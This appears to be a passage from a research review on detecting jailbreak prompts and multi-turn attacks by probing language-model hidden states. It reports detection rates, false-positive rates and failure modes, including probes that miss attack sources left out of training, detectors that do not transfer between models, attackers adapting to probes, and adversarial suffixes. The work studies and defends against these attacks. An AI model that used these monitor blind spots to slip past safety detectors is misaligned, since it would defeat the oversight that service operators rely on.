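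The whole-message method uses the sequence of hidden states instead. Doda reduced each hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states. One model learned from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. The score for a message of T tokens is:

s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)]

Here z is the sequence of reduced hidden states. A positive score means the sequence fits the harmful model better, and the detector flags messages that score above a threshold chosen using the training prompts.

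The method recovered between 89.8% and 94.5% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, with fewer false alarms. Prompt length may have contributed, because jailbreak templates make requests longer and longer harmless prompts tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.48. Doda describes the method as a diagnostic tool and leaves length-controlled tests to future work. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates would show whether the method detects harm or just the template.

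### What wider training data might change

Doda's probes caught at least 99.2% of plain requests from one harmful collection and at least 96.2% from another. Wang and colleagues' probes, when trained on other collections, caught fewer than half of the requests in the same two. Both results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from probes that weren't trained on either collection, so probes on hidden states can transfer to new collections much better than Wang and colleagues found. Training data are a likely reason for the difference, though the probes also had different designs. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless collection, with at most 500 prompts from each.

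In *Latent Adversarial Detection*, Kulkarni (2026) varied the training data more directly. The study covers attacks spread over several messages, each of which may look innocent. The detector uses the hidden state at the end of each user message, along with five numbers that describe how far and how fast the hidden states have moved during the conversation.

Detectors trained only on artificial conversations caught 93.8% of attacks in new artificial conversations, with 3.5% false positives, but they flagged 99.1% of harmless real conversations. Kulkarni then added real conversations and a third source to the training data. The best detector caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test set, with 2.4% false positives.

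That test set came from the same three sources. When Kulkarni left one source out of the training data, the detector caught none of the attacks from it. When Kulkarni left out the real conversations, the detector flagged all the harmless ones as attacks. Even with real conversations in the training data, it caught only 47% to 71% of the attacks among them. Kulkarni's experiments suggest that adding sources to the training data helps a detector handle those sources but doesn't enable it to recognize attacks in general. The detectors also didn't transfer between language models, so an owner who changes models would need to train a new detector.

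Adding more examples of the same kind probably wouldn't solve the problem that Wang and colleagues found. Training a probe to detect harm requires harmful and harmless requests with the same phrasing, so that the probe can't use phrasing to tell them apart. For a probe that detects disguise, the training data should include harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, and plain harmful requests labelled as undisguised. Such examples would remove some shortcuts, but the probe might still rely on others.

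Kulkarni and the other researchers in this section tested open models on collected prompts. A commercial service would receive far more varied text, and attackers could adapt to the probe. Such adaptation weakened many of the image detectors described earlier. A service would also have to measure false positives on its own traffic, because the rate can differ greatly between collections of prompts.

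### What a reviewer can learn from a score

A reviewer who sees a probe score of 0.95 knows that the hidden state resembles the positive examples used to train the probe. To interpret the score, the reviewer also has to know what those examples were. If they were disguised harmful requests and the negative examples were plain harmless ones, the reviewer can't tell from the score whether the probe responded to the harm or the disguise.

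A probe's score is not the probability that an alarm is genuine. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 4% of the alarms from Kulkarni's best detector would be correct. A low score is weak evidence that a conversation is not an attack, because the probe may have read the wrong token or may not have been trained on that kind of attack.

The reviewer of a fluent prompt can read the request, which is a large advantage over someone inspecting an altered photograph. If the prompt asks how to stop a Python process, the reviewer can dismiss the alarm without understanding the probe. For a long prompt, scores for each token might suggest where to start reading, but Doda's harmless prompts show that a high score in one place isn't enough to justify blocking a user. The reviewer could also ask the language model whether the request is harmful, which worked well on the plain requests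 that Wang and colleagues tested.

When a prompt contains a nonsense suffix, a reviewer can still read the request before the suffix and judge whether it is harmful. The reviewer can use high perplexity to help identify the suffix, and compare it with random suffixes to see whether it suppresses the refusal direction. The reviewer could not learn from either check what the suffix means, and it may have no meaning that a person could recognise.
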